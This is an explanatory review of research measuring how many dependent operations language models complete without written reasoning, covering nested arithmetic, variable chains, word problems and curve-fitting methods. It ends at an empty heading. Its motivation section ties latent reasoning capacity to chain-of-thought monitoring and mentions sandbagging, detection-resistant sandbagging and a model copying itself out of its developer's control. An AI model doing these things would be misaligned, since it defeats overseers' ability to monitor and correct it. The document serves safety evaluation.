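# How many chained operations language models complete in one forward pass: nested arithmetic, variable tracking and word problems

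## What is being counted when a model chains operations without writing them down?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks) and produces the next one. It writes a paragraph by repeating this a hundred times or so. Current models usually write out some working before they answer a hard question, and people can read that working. They can also answer directly. If a user asks for (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) and accepts only a number, any calculation before "25" happens inside the network. Researchers measure how much calculation the network can do this way by making such questions longer, one operation at a time, until the answers go wrong. The meaning of the resulting number depends on how the network runs and on what counts as an operation.

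### One forward pass

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) draw the transformer as a row of columns, one for each input token. At the bottom of each column, the network turns the token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes up through a stack of layers, commonly 12 to 96 and sometimes more, and each layer adds to it. The network uses the vector at the top of the last column to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. This run from the input to a single output token is a forward pass. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations.

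A layer has two parts. In the attention part, a column takes a weighted sum of information from its own vector and from the vectors of earlier columns, with weights that the network computes afresh for each input. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result within the column. Writing h(i, l) for the vector in column i after l layers, and leaving out some rescaling, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, in effect define the step from one layer to the next as

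m(i, l) = h(i, l) + attention(h(1, l), …, h(i, l))

h(i, l + 1) = m(i, l) + feedforward(m(i, l))

Column i draws only on columns 1 to i, so information moves from left to right. Layer l + 1 draws only on layer l, so information also moves up through the layers and never down.

In the prompt "a = 7, b = a + 5, c = b × 2, d = c − 9, d = ", the columns over "b = a + 5" can already hold the value 12, so the network can compute partial results over the prompt itself instead of leaving everything to the last column. But if the 12 is ready only at layer 20 (the layer numbers here are invented), a later column can't use it before layer 21. If doubling it takes until layer 35, the subtraction can't start before layer 36. A longer prompt adds columns, so more calculations can run in parallel, but in an ordinary transformer every path from the 7 to the answer still has to fit within the same fixed number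 of layers.

Written steps get around this. After each forward pass, the software appends the new token to the input and runs the network again, and the new token gets its own column, starting from the first layer. When a model writes "b = 12", a result from the last layer becomes input to the first. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe this as a form of working memory and point out that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only this way. Li, Liu and colleagues describe the effect in terms of serial computations, which have to happen one after another. The network's depth limits how many a model can do without written steps, but writing T steps raises the possible number to T.

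Researchers call such intermediate writing chain of thought, or reasoning text. A direct answer is an answer with no reasoning text before it. A latent operation is a calculation or lookup whose result the network uses internally but never writes out. *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* (meemi and Järviniemi, 2024) describes a task in which the prompt lists the values of a function f for the numbers 1 to 30, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 has to apply f twice to 25. The list contains f(25) = 20 and f(20) = 15, so the answer is 15. The 20 doesn't appear in the output, so if the network found it on the way to the answer, that lookup was a latent operation.

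The 15 in this example is also a single token, so the model produces it in one forward pass. A long number usually takes several tokens, and the model takes the first digits as input before producing the last ones. That is still a direct answer in the ordinary sense, but it takes more than one forward pass.

The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes written and unwritten reasoning in the same formal terms. In both, the model first produces a trace of intermediate steps and then an answer that depends on the trace. The apparent difference is whether the trace is output as text. This similarity is a little misleading for counting operations, because a written trace can continue for as long as the model keeps writing, whereas the hidden trace behind a single token ends at the top layer.

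This holds for ordinary transformers. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token, so *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, multiplies the depth of one loop by the number of loops. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth …*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes looped designs in which the early loops of one column can use what the late loops of an earlier column stored. The longest hidden path could then grow with the length of the text.

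### Three families of problems

Experimenters mostly use problems that a program can generate and whose operations it can count. The simplest are nested expressions such as (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), and larger ones have brackets inside brackets. In a chain of assignments, each line gives a variable a new value, usually in terms of earlier ones. In the example above, the values are a = 7, b = 12, c = 24 and d = 15. With these chains, the model has to find the right variable as well as do the arithmetic.

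School word problems describe a situation and leave the solver to work out what to calculate, as in "A babysitter earns $12 an hour. How much does she earn in 50 minutes?" *Investigating equation-only reasoning in large language models* reduces a problem of this kind to two equations, 12/60 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 50 = 10. The problem doesn't state either equation, or that an hour has 60 minutes. A model that gets such a problem wrong may have made a mistake in carrying out the arithmetic, or it may not have worked out which arithmetic to do.

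The families overlap. Meemi and Järviniemi gave GPT-3.5 a story about a pile of 11 rocks. Someone adds 4, multiplies the number by 2, adds 1, multiplies by 5 and adds 3, which leaves 158. Although this is worded as a story, it is effectively a nested expression, since each sentence corresponds to exactly one operation and the sentences come in the right order. The results were broadly similar when they posed the same sort of problem as bare expressions.

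### Listed steps and dependent depth

The simplest count is the number of operations that a problem states, whether or not the answer depends on them. These are its listed steps. To see how many must follow one another, one draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each operation to every operation that needs its result:

```
2 + 3 = 5  ──┐
             ├──>  5 × 5 = 25
4 + 1 = 5  ──┘

7 + 5 = 12  ──>  12 × 2 = 24  ──>  24 − 9 = 15
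```

Both problems have three listed steps. In the nested expression, the two additions don't depend on each other, so a network can do them in the same layers and multiply afterwards. In the assignment chain, each line depends on the one before it, so the operations must be done in order. Dependent depth is the number of operations in the longest chain where each needs the previous result. It is two for the expression and three for the assignment chain. The limited number of layers constrains dependent depth, while the number of listed steps better indicates how much the network must keep track of at once.

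In longer problems the two counts can differ widely. The LessWrong post on looped transformers introduces a test named LatentMathBench. Its sample prompt sets starting values for the variables a, b, c and d, lists twenty assignments to them, and asks for the final value of d. Only eleven of the twenty lines contribute to the answer, which is 9. The sixteenth line, for instance, sets d to b − 2, which overwrites d's earlier value. The longest chain of dependent operations among the eleven lines has eight operations, so treating the twenty steps as twenty operations in a row would overstate the depth by a factor of 2.5.

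A model may have to chain more than eight operations, because the question comes at the end of the prompt. Attention reaches only to the left, so the columns over the assignments cannot use the question. A network that keeps a running value for each variable, line by line, has to carry out all twenty updates, and the longest path among them has ten operations. The prompt format encourages this approach. The instructions tell the model to compute intermediate results as it processes the input, and each assignment ends in a comment such as "think: b is now ...", which gives the network a few extra columns in which to compute the new value.

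A long sum can be computed in fewer sequential steps than it has additions. Worked from left to right, 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 5 + 9 + 2 + 6 is a chain of seven additions, each after the first using the previous result. But the grouping doesn't affect the total, so one can add neighbours in pairs (4, 5, 14, 8), add the pairs (9, 22), and add once more to get 31. This still takes seven additions, but on three levels instead of seven. In general, n numbers need about log₂ n levels, so a thousand numbers need ten. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the same tree of pairs to calculate the depth of a network's own internal sums. The method applies to any operation that allows regrouping, such as multiplication or taking a maximum.

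A transformer may not need the tree. Attention is a weighted sum over columns, and Li, Liu and colleagues found that a single layer is enough to learn whether a string of ones and zeros adds up to an odd number. With increasing fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), GPT-3.5 learned to add at least about 50 numbers with no sign of a limit, but it reached only five operations on expressions that alternate addition and multiplication. Meemi and Järviniemi took this as a sign that the model uses a different method for plain sums. It is hard to explain the result otherwise, so the number of terms a model can add is almost no evidence of how many dependent operations it can complete.

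Many test problems mix addition with multiplication because this blocks the simple regrouping, but it does not block every regrouping. The rock-pile story turns a starting number x into 10x + 48, and a solver can work out the 10 and the 48 without knowing x. This method takes eight operations on four levels, while the obvious method takes five operations on five levels. The reduction in levels is small here but grows with the length of the chain. Dependent depth therefore describes a problem as written and solved in the obvious order, and is not a proven minimum. A right answer on a problem of depth eight does not by itself show that the model performed eight operations in sequence, because it may have found a shortcut.

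### Why people count

Much of the interest comes from AI safety. One way to oversee a model is to have an automated monitor read its reasoning text and flag signs of bad intent. This works best on tasks that the model cannot do without the text. Korbak and colleagues argue that sufficiently hard tasks are of this kind for transformers, but warn that fewer tasks will be as models do more complex reasoning in their activations. The measurements they ask for include tests of how well models reason without writing, for example in a single forward pass. Meemi and Järviniemi had the same concern, because plans for supervising AI systems depend partly on being able to put an upper limit on unwritten reasoning.

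A model's architecture limits how much computation it can do without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable step and the next. The limit does not show how much of the available depth a trained model has learned to use. Counting completed operations measures that more directly, and Redwood Research treats the two kinds of measurement as complementary.

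Nobody knows how large a count would have to be before it mattered, but Subramani (2026) offers a guess in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*. Subramani counts "hops", single steps of recall or inference, in questions such as which element has as many protons as some inventor's surname has letters. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, needs about zero to three hops. Sandbagging that survives determined attempts to detect it would need a moderate to high number, and a model would need a lot to copy itself out of its developer's control. Nobody knows how many additions are equivalent to one step of a plan, so an arithmetic count cannot simply replace hops in these estimates.

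Training text is full of single sums, but a model that can add 7 and 5 and can double 12 may still be unable to double the sum of 7 and 5 in one forward pass. To do this, the sum must be available in an early enough layer and in a form that the doubling procedure can use. A network that did all its doubling in layers 20 to 30 and all its adding in layers 30 to 40 could do each operation alone but not this combination. Success on problems that need two or more dependent operations is therefore evidence that the model can combine procedures it learned separately, provided that it has not simply memorized the value of the inner part.

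## How is a model's accuracy turned into a number of operations?

A model's accuracy can be turned into a 50% length, the number of operations at which its direct answers are right half the time. In one question, Subramani asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra had to answer at once, and it was right in all 20 attempts. Accuracy fell to 70% when Subramani replaced "Belgrade" with a description, the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube. It fell to 62% when the Danube was in turn described as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when Ulm was described as Albert Einstein's birth city. If the Belgrade version has three steps (inventor, letters, element), the others have four, five and six. A straight line between the last two scores crosses 50%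 at about 5.3 steps, which is the 50% length.

A figure obtained this way is very rough, because four right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%. All 20 attempts also used the same question, so they are weak evidence about other six-step questions. When a program generates the problems, an experimenter can draw hundreds of different ones at each length. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, took 200 samples per length by default, so a score of 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

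### Getting an answer with no working

Many current models write reasoning text by default, often hidden from users. Experimenters turn reasoning off where the developer offers that setting, and use a prompt to suppress any that remains. Subramani's prompt begins "Do not reason, deliberate, or work anything out" and requires the final answer on the first token. The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a similar prompt, which puts the model in "immediate-recall mode" and forbids planning, checking and scratch space. Its experimenters also set Astra's reasoning effort to low.

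A model can ignore a prompt, so experimenters also check whether it reasoned before answering. OpenAI's interface reports how many reasoning tokens went into each answer. The count was zero for all 540 of Subramani's Astra samples, and for all 71,000 in one set of runs for the time-horizon post. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* ran the same check on LatentMathBench, its test of variable assignments, and excluded any answer that used reasoning. A cap on output length is a cruder safeguard. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) stopped each reply after ten tokens, which leaves room for a short answer and very little working.

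The developer reports the token count, and outsiders cannot verify it. Subramani offers indirect evidence that the count is right. Astra still got some of the hardest questions wrong, and it would probably have answered them correctly if it had used hidden written reasoning.

LatentMathBench has no results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests as apparent attempts to reverse-engineer the model or copy its outputs. Hagendorff and Fabi left out reasoning models, partly because some of them could have worked out the answer in thinking that outsiders couldn't inspect.

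### Answers longer than one token

A model that writes the answer 158 digit by digit needs three forward passes, and the later passes can use the digits already written. This probably helps little with arithmetic, because the model must estimate the total before it can write the 1, and the 1 carries little information. However, the model can leave the exact last digit to a later pass. In longer outputs, such as computer programs, the early tokens can hold intermediate results. The time-horizon post therefore separates 31 tests with single-token answers from six in which the model generates more than one token.

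Hagendorff and Fabi found another way to put the decision into the first token. In a typical item, the model must answer an unrelated question in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The language of the reply shows which sum the model treated as larger. But a model may do the sums correctly and still fail to switch out of English, so a low score does not necessarily mean weak arithmetic.

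### Fitting the curve

Scores at individual lengths are noisy, so experimenters fit a smooth curve through them. A common choice is the logistic curve:

p(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(s × (n − L)))

Here n is the number of operations, p(n) is the share of correct answers, and s is how steeply accuracy falls. L is the 50% length, because at n = L the exponential equals 1 and p is one half. If a model can get answers right by guessing, the experimenter first corrects for the guessing floor, which is the accuracy it would get by always giving the most likely answer.

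The same curve gives a length for any other criterion. For p to be 0.8, the exponential has to equal 1/4, which gives

80% length = L − 1.39 / s

With L = 8 and s = 0.7, the 80% length is six operations. If the curve is flatter, with s = 0.35, the 80% length drops to four while the 50% length stays at eight. A reported number of operations is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy threshold behind it. The 80% length is closer to what people usually mean when they say a model "can do" something, although one in five answers at that length is still wrong.

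### Slips or a ceiling?

Ordinary mistakes also make accuracy fall with length, so the 50% length is not necessarily the depth that the network's layers allow. Suppose a model gets each operation right with probability q, independently of the others, and any error makes the final answer wrong. Its accuracy on k operations is then q to the power k, and its 50% length is ln 0.5 / ln q. This is about 6.6 for q = 0.9, 13.5 for q = 0.95 and 69 for q = 0.99, even though the calculation assumes no limit on how many operations the model can chain. If a new model has twice the 50% length of its predecessor, it may be able to use more of its depth, or it may just make about half as many errors per operation.

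Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula of this kind fits real errors poorly, and propose a different one. In their account, the network's final vector differs slightly from the one a perfect network would compute. At each step the model should attend to only a few tokens, but it also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. The same attention parameters apply throughout, so these errors can point in the same direction and add up as the problem gets longer. The model picks a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold.

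To get a formula, they assume that the error has d components, each following a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length c. Accuracy is the probability that the squares of the components add up to less than the squared threshold:

a(c) = γ(d/2, d / (2rc²)) / Γ(d/2)

Γ is the gamma function, and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which stops the same integral early. The parameter r measures the noise, and d is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions for the answer. For d = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)). Accuracy stays near 100% on short problems because small errors don't reach the threshold. On very long problems, it falls in proportion to 1/c^d.

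The table compares the two kinds of error with a hard ceiling. Its parameters are invented and give both error curves a 50% length of 6.6.

| Operations | Independent slips (q = 0.9) | Accumulating error (d = 2, r = 1/30) | Hard ceiling at six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 66% | 85% | 100% |
| 6 | 53% | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 43% | 37% | guessing floor |
| 12 | 28% | 19% | guessing floor |
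| 20 | 12% | 7% | guessing floor |

The 50% length barely distinguishes these cases. The 80% length separates them better, at 2.1 for independent slips, 4.3 for accumulating error and about six for the ceiling. Short problems are therefore quite informative, even though they look too easy to be worth testing.

A steep fall in accuracy doesn't prove that there is a ceiling on the number of steps. Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with reasoning text switched on, so the number of layers did not cap the number of steps. In one of their eight tasks, each step multiplies the running value by one small number and adds another, much like the problems other researchers use to test models that answer directly. The fitted parameters for Flash (d of about 14) imply 80% accuracy at roughly 90 steps and 50% at roughly 105, which would look like a sudden drop on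 a graph. For Pro (d of about 1), they imply 80% at about 100 steps and 50% at nearly 200.

These results apply to direct answers only by analogy. If anything, I expect error to build up faster in direct answers, because a latent chain lacks a correction that Raju and Netrapalli describe. Each written token forces the network's vector back to a clean symbol, which removes small errors.

A smooth accuracy curve does not rule out a ceiling. Some operations may need more layers than others, so one problem hits the limit after five steps and another after nine. Averaging over many such problems produces a gradual decline, even if each problem has a sharp limit.

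Varying the number of operations and the dependent depth separately would give better evidence. A balanced expression over 16 numbers has 15 operations but a depth of four, while a chain of 15 operations has a depth of 15. If the model gets each operation right independently with probability q = 0.9, its expected accuracy is 21% on both. If it is instead limited to a depth of six, it would solve the balanced expression and fail on the chain.

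Experimenters can also measure q directly by testing single operations in the same format and with numbers of the same size. If a model got 99.9% of these right and made independent errors at the same rate in a chain, its 50% length would be about 700. A measured length of seven would need another explanation. There might be a ceiling on the number of operations the model can chain, or the model might be less reliable when an operation uses a value computed inside the network than when it uses one printed in the prompt.

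All of this assumes that the model uses one method at every length. Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, and they suspect that the model switched methods as the numbers got longer. The formula fitted again when their prompt imposed a single procedure.

### What else moves the count

The size of the numbers affects accuracy even when the operation count stays the same. In one of Hagendorff and Fabi's experiments, every item required the model to check a single sum against a wrong result, and the numbers gradually grew. Accuracy dropped by 65.9% for Qwen2.5-72B and by 5.9% for GPT-4.5. The wrong result was about 20% off, so a rough estimate would have been enough. Large numbers also tend to give answers with several digits, all of which have to be right.

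The choice of operators also affects the measured length. LatentMathBench reports that on some long problems with one variable, Astra could apparently predict the result without doing every step. The paper then tests one version that only swaps values and another that uses addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. Every model scored lower on these versions, and Astra's 50% length went from roughly four times that of the next-best OpenAI model to about three times.

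A reader of the same post suggested that Astra manages many more steps on LatentMathBench than on Subramani's questions because of the order in which the information appears. LatentMathBench gives the earliest operations first, so the network can start computing as soon as it has read them. In "the inventor whose name the airport of Belgrade bears", the starting point, Belgrade, comes near the end, so the columns before it cannot begin the computation. The suggestion is plausible, but the two tests also differ in subject matter. A fair test would present the same problems in both orders.

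Prompts also differ between experiments. Hagendorff and Fabi showed each model an example item, while Subramani's prompts contained only instructions and the question. A worked example can make the format clearer without improving the model's ability to chain operations. Fine-tuning goes further because it can teach the model a method that suits the test. GPT-3.5, for example, learned to add about 50 numbers at once through fine-tuning.

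Adding meaningless text to a prompt can raise a model's score. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics when counting numbers followed the problem. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. For Astra, 500 such filler tokens raised a score of 77% by about 12 points, but ten of them lowered its score on a different test by 14 points. Filler adds token positions but no layers, so a gain from it is not evidence of greater depth.

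### Minutes instead of operations

Many tasks have no agreed number of operations. The research organization METR popularized measuring tasks instead by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, applied this method to direct answers on mathematics problems and found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5. The human times were estimated by Opus 4.5 rather than measured.

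The time a person needs for a task can't be converted into a number of operations. Adding fifty numbers takes a person a while, yet a transformer may do it in very few serial steps. Subramani thinks that the questions Astra often gets wrong would take people who know the relevant facts less than two minutes. The time-horizon post gives separate figures for 16 tests where Astra's results allow a usable estimate, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a test of monitoring another AI's actions. An average over such a range depends heavily on which tests are included. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly considers its cybersecurity time horizons valid only for tasks like those in its own set.

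Astra's horizon is also hard to estimate because the set has few long tasks on which it reliably fails. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests. The fit uses the logarithm of human time in place of n, and without failures on long tasks, the data barely constrain where the curve drops. With the 31 single-token tests, the fitted 50% horizon was 2.5 hours, and the 95% interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task.

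The experimenters therefore added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on each. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The upper end of the interval depends largely on that assumption. With one imaginary test instead of ten, the median estimate is about an hour and the interval reaches 219 hours. The experimenters argue that success on very long tasks without reasoning text would be surprising, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles. But nobody has tested it on the missing tasks, and if a model fails 15-second puzzles and passes some hour-long tests, its success rate may not follow a logistic curve as the time humans need for a task increases.

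The 80% horizon is much steadier because it falls in a range where the set has plenty of real tasks. It was one minute without the imaginary tests and a minute and a half with them. The 50% horizon of the earlier GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with an interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so even the increase from one model to the next is uncertain when measured by time horizon. Generated arithmetic has the advantage that when a model gets every chain of ten operations right, the experimenter can generate chains of twenty, and keep lengthening them until the model makes mistakes.

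## How many operations do models complete in nested arithmetic?

In 2024, GPT-3.5 could complete about five alternating additions and multiplications, or about six lookups in a row, when told to reply with a single number. It could do this only after fine-tuning on about a thousand examples of each task. With 50 worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, it could apply a function defined on only six numbers twice with about 60% accuracy, and it was poor at applying it three times.

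### GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning

In the lookup task, the model had to apply a function k times to a starting number. The function was a permutation of the numbers 1 to 30. The experimenters left out cases where the chain returned to its start within k steps. They trained the model on 900 examples, 100 for each k from 2 to 10. Accuracy fell gradually from k = 2 to k = 6, and from k = 7 the model did no better than guessing. It was almost as accurate on lists of 50 numbers as on lists of 30, so it had probably learned a fairly general procedure.

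The arithmetic task was the story of the rock pile, which started with 3 to 20 rocks. Each addition was between 1 and 5, and each multiplier was between 2 and 5. After 1,200 examples, 200 for each length from two to seven operations, the model had learned chains of up to five operations. The limit was the same for bare expressions. A first version also included subtraction and division, but the experimenters dropped them because that version seemed too difficult.

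The numbers grow as the chain gets longer. The sixth operation, which is the third multiplication, raises the largest possible answer from 655 to 3,275. The limit of five operations may therefore partly reflect the size of the numbers.

The same model learned to add about 50 numbers, but this is a different kind of result because each number in a sum contributes the same amount whatever the others are. In ((x + 2) × 3 + 1) × 4, the 2 contributes 24 to the total and the 1 contributes 4, so the network must account for every later multiplier to determine a number's contribution. In x + 2 + 3 + 1 + 4, it can determine all the contributions at once and add them together.

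Another experiment used sequences in which the model computes each term from earlier ones. GPT-3.5 did poorly on nearly every variation, and the experiment produced no usable count of operations.

### Two chains at once

The experimenters asked GPT-3.5 for the sum of two results: one function applied k times to one number, plus another function applied m times to another. If the number of layers were the only limit, the model should have managed these two chains of lookups about as well as one, since neither depends on the other. It did so badly that the experimenters cut the functions from 30 numbers to six and added easier mixtures to the training examples. The model then solved nearly every case with one lookup in each function, but failed when each function needed two. It had some success with two lookups in the second function and one or none in the first, but no success the other way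 round. The experimenters couldn't explain this difference.

Results were similar for problems with two rock piles. After 1,700 examples, the model had more or less learned problems with three operations on one pile and one on the other. Adding the piles together is a fifth operation, so the total was no higher than for a single pile. The model may also have had slight success with three operations on one pile and two on the other, which makes six including the addition, but the numbers in those problems are smaller than in a single chain of five. These results are not evidence that GPT-3.5 benefited from being able to work in parallel.

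One objection is that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may adjust only a small add-on to the network, a light form of training that tends to be better at teaching facts than new skills. The failure would then be weak evidence of what GPT-3.5 could have learned from full training. The experimenters replied that fine-tuning had clearly beaten 50 worked examples, but they accepted that heavier training might produce a model of the same size that could do the task. They had therefore shown only that GPT-3.5 did not do much parallel work with light training.

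### Nested function calls

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make more controlled tests possible. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, gave eleven of them short programs in this style:

```
def cup(x): return x + 3
def road(x): return cup(x) + 1
def leaf(x): return road(x) + 2
```

The model has to give the value of a call such as leaf(5). Here leaf calls road, and road calls cup, so the model must work out the value of cup (8), then road (9), then leaf (11). This chain has a depth of three, and the experiment went up to 24. Every program had the functions in the chain, two unused functions and enough comment lines to reach 26 lines, so a deeper chain didn't make the prompt longer. Four worked examples came before each question.

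The models could write at most eight tokens. A cap like this doesn't enforce a single forward pass, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) acknowledges about its own short caps. The scoring rule is a better safeguard. Zhang and colleagues scored the first integer in the reply, so if a model had started writing out partial sums, the first one would have counted as its answer.

The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. They came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Phi-4 and Mistral families, with thinking mode off for Qwen3. On a single function, accuracy ranged from 88% to 100%. At depth four no model got more than 52% right, and at depth eight none got more than 15%.

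The largest depth at which a model answered at least 80% of problems correctly was three for Qwen2.5 32B, two for Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 and Mistral-Small-24B, and one for the other seven models. These results come from 100 problems at each depth, where a score of 80% has a standard error of four points, so the depths for some models could easily be off by one.

Working out which function calls which was probably not the models' main difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues added the order of the calls to the prompt, accuracy averaged over the depths changed by at most nine percentage points.

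They also split the chain into one model call per level. The first call returned the value of the innermost function, and a program put that value into the next prompt. For the eight Qwen, Phi and Mistral models, accuracy at depth eight rose from 1–15% to 43–99%. Mistral-Small-24B still got 70% of the chains right at depth 24.

Errors on individual operations don't fully explain the failures in a single call. If errors in separate calls are independent, these scores imply that Mistral-Small-24B got each level right about 98.5% of the time. At that rate, its accuracy in a single call would stay above 80% until about depth 15, but it fell below 80% after depth two. The other models fit the same pattern. If individual errors were the only cause, even the weakest of the eight would score about 66% at depth four in a single call, but the best model scored 52%. The experiment can't show whether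 these models run out of usable layers or handle internally computed values less reliably than printed ones.

Evaluating one level per call did not help the three OLMo-2 models. With this method they got 4% to 6% right at depth eight and 37% to 59% at depth two, compared with 43% to 72% at depth two in a single call. Since they got at least 88% of single functions right, two independent calls should both have succeeded at least about 77% of the time. The changed prompt probably lowered their accuracy.

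Accuracy was also lower when each call covered more than one level. For the four models with an 80% depth of two or three, accuracy at depth eight was 24% to 51% when each call covered that many levels, compared with 43% to 99% when each call covered one. The larger calls can fail up to a fifth of the time, so an error is likely to occur somewhere in the three or four calls needed to reach depth eight.

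### What guessing would score

Every function in this test adds 1, 2 or 3, so a chain of eight adds between 8 and 24, and totals in the middle are much more common than totals at the ends. If the three constants are equally likely, 1,107 of the 3⁸ = 6,561 possible chains add exactly 16. A model that ignored the constants, counted the functions and added 16 to the starting number would be right about 17% of the time.

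| Depth | Measured accuracy in one call | Guessing the likeliest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88–100% | 33% |
| 4 | at most 52% | 23% |
| 8 | at most 15% | 17% |

All eleven models scored below the guessing floor at depth eight. Their scores there are therefore no evidence that any of them completed a chain of eight operations, and the difference between a model at 1% and one at 15% may not reflect a difference in how many operations they can complete. Scores this low also show that the models weren't using the guessing strategy that sets the floor, so subtracting the floor from every score would overcorrect.

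A model could also follow most of the chain and guess the rest. With one or two functions left, the best guess is right a third of the time, whatever the total depth, so a model could score up to 33% without completing a single chain. The best model's 52% at depth four is too far above this to be luck on 200 problems, so it presumably did complete some chains. But it could have reached that score by completing only 28% of them and guessing correctly on a third of the remaining 72%. Similarly, a model that scored 80% could have completed only 70% of the chains. Drawing the constants from a wider range would make guesses less likely to be right, but it would also make each addition harder.

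A model could also avoid working through the chain one step at a time. The value of leaf(5) is 5 + 3 + 1 + 2 in any order, so a network that identified the functions in the chain could add all their constants at once, as GPT-3.5 learned to do with 50 numbers. The eleven models evidently didn't do this well, even when the prompt listed the chain. This may be entirely because GPT-3.5 had extensive training on sums, while these models had only four examples. In another experiment in the same paper, small models trained on nested plans reached a depth that depended on their training examples rather than their number of layers.

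### Bracketed expressions from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro

For frontier models, the widest comparison uses expressions of five to seven operations. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, generated them from whole numbers between −99 and 99 and gave them to 17 models. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means dividing and rounding down to a whole number. Working from the inside, −35 × 23 is −805, dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The left bracket is 133, so the answer is 2,034. The expression has six listed steps and a dependent depth of five, because the network can work out the 133 while it is doing something else.

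Each prompt contained ten solved problems and an instruction to answer immediately. The table gives the share of correct answers for eleven of the models on 600 problems, first with each problem stated once and then with it stated ten times.

| Model | Stated once | Stated ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% |
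| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

Progress was uneven. GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.2 was right about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro. The lowest scores may reflect little calculation. Dividing a small number by a larger one and rounding down always gives 0 or −1, so a model could guess the answers to some of these expressions.

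The second column is relevant to whether models can work in parallel. Extra copies add columns but no layers. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them, which is consistent with its failure on two chains at once. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 13 points, so newer models can apparently use the extra columns on the same kind of arithmetic, although this doesn't show that they would pass the two-chain test.

The prompt format can also lower accuracy. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 100 after the problem as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2% to 31.8%, while Opus 4.5's rose by 12 points. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the same problems ranged from 32% to 68%, depending only on the rest of the prompt.

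The table covers a single band of lengths, so it ranks the models but doesn't show how many operations each can handle before its accuracy falls to 50%. On other arithmetic problems, which vary the number of operations, that point is about 5.2 operations for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 3.8 for GPT-5.2. The two sets of results agree fairly well. If every operation carried the same independent chance of error, Opus 4.5 would get 45% of six-operation problems right, close to the 46.8% in the table, and GPT-5.2 would get 33%, somewhat above its actual 25%. This is only a rough check because the problems and prompts differ, and it doesn't show that independent errors are the cause of the failures.

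Published counts for arithmetic expressions seem to stop with the models of late 2025, with apparently none for Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer counts, which include GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, come from chains of variable assignments, where GPT-6 Astra is far ahead. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports much higher scores for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning, including multi-hop lookups. The best models of late 2026 can therefore probably complete well over 5.2 operations in arithmetic expressions, but these results don't measure how many.

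### Deep and shallow expressions in ChatGPT-5 Instant

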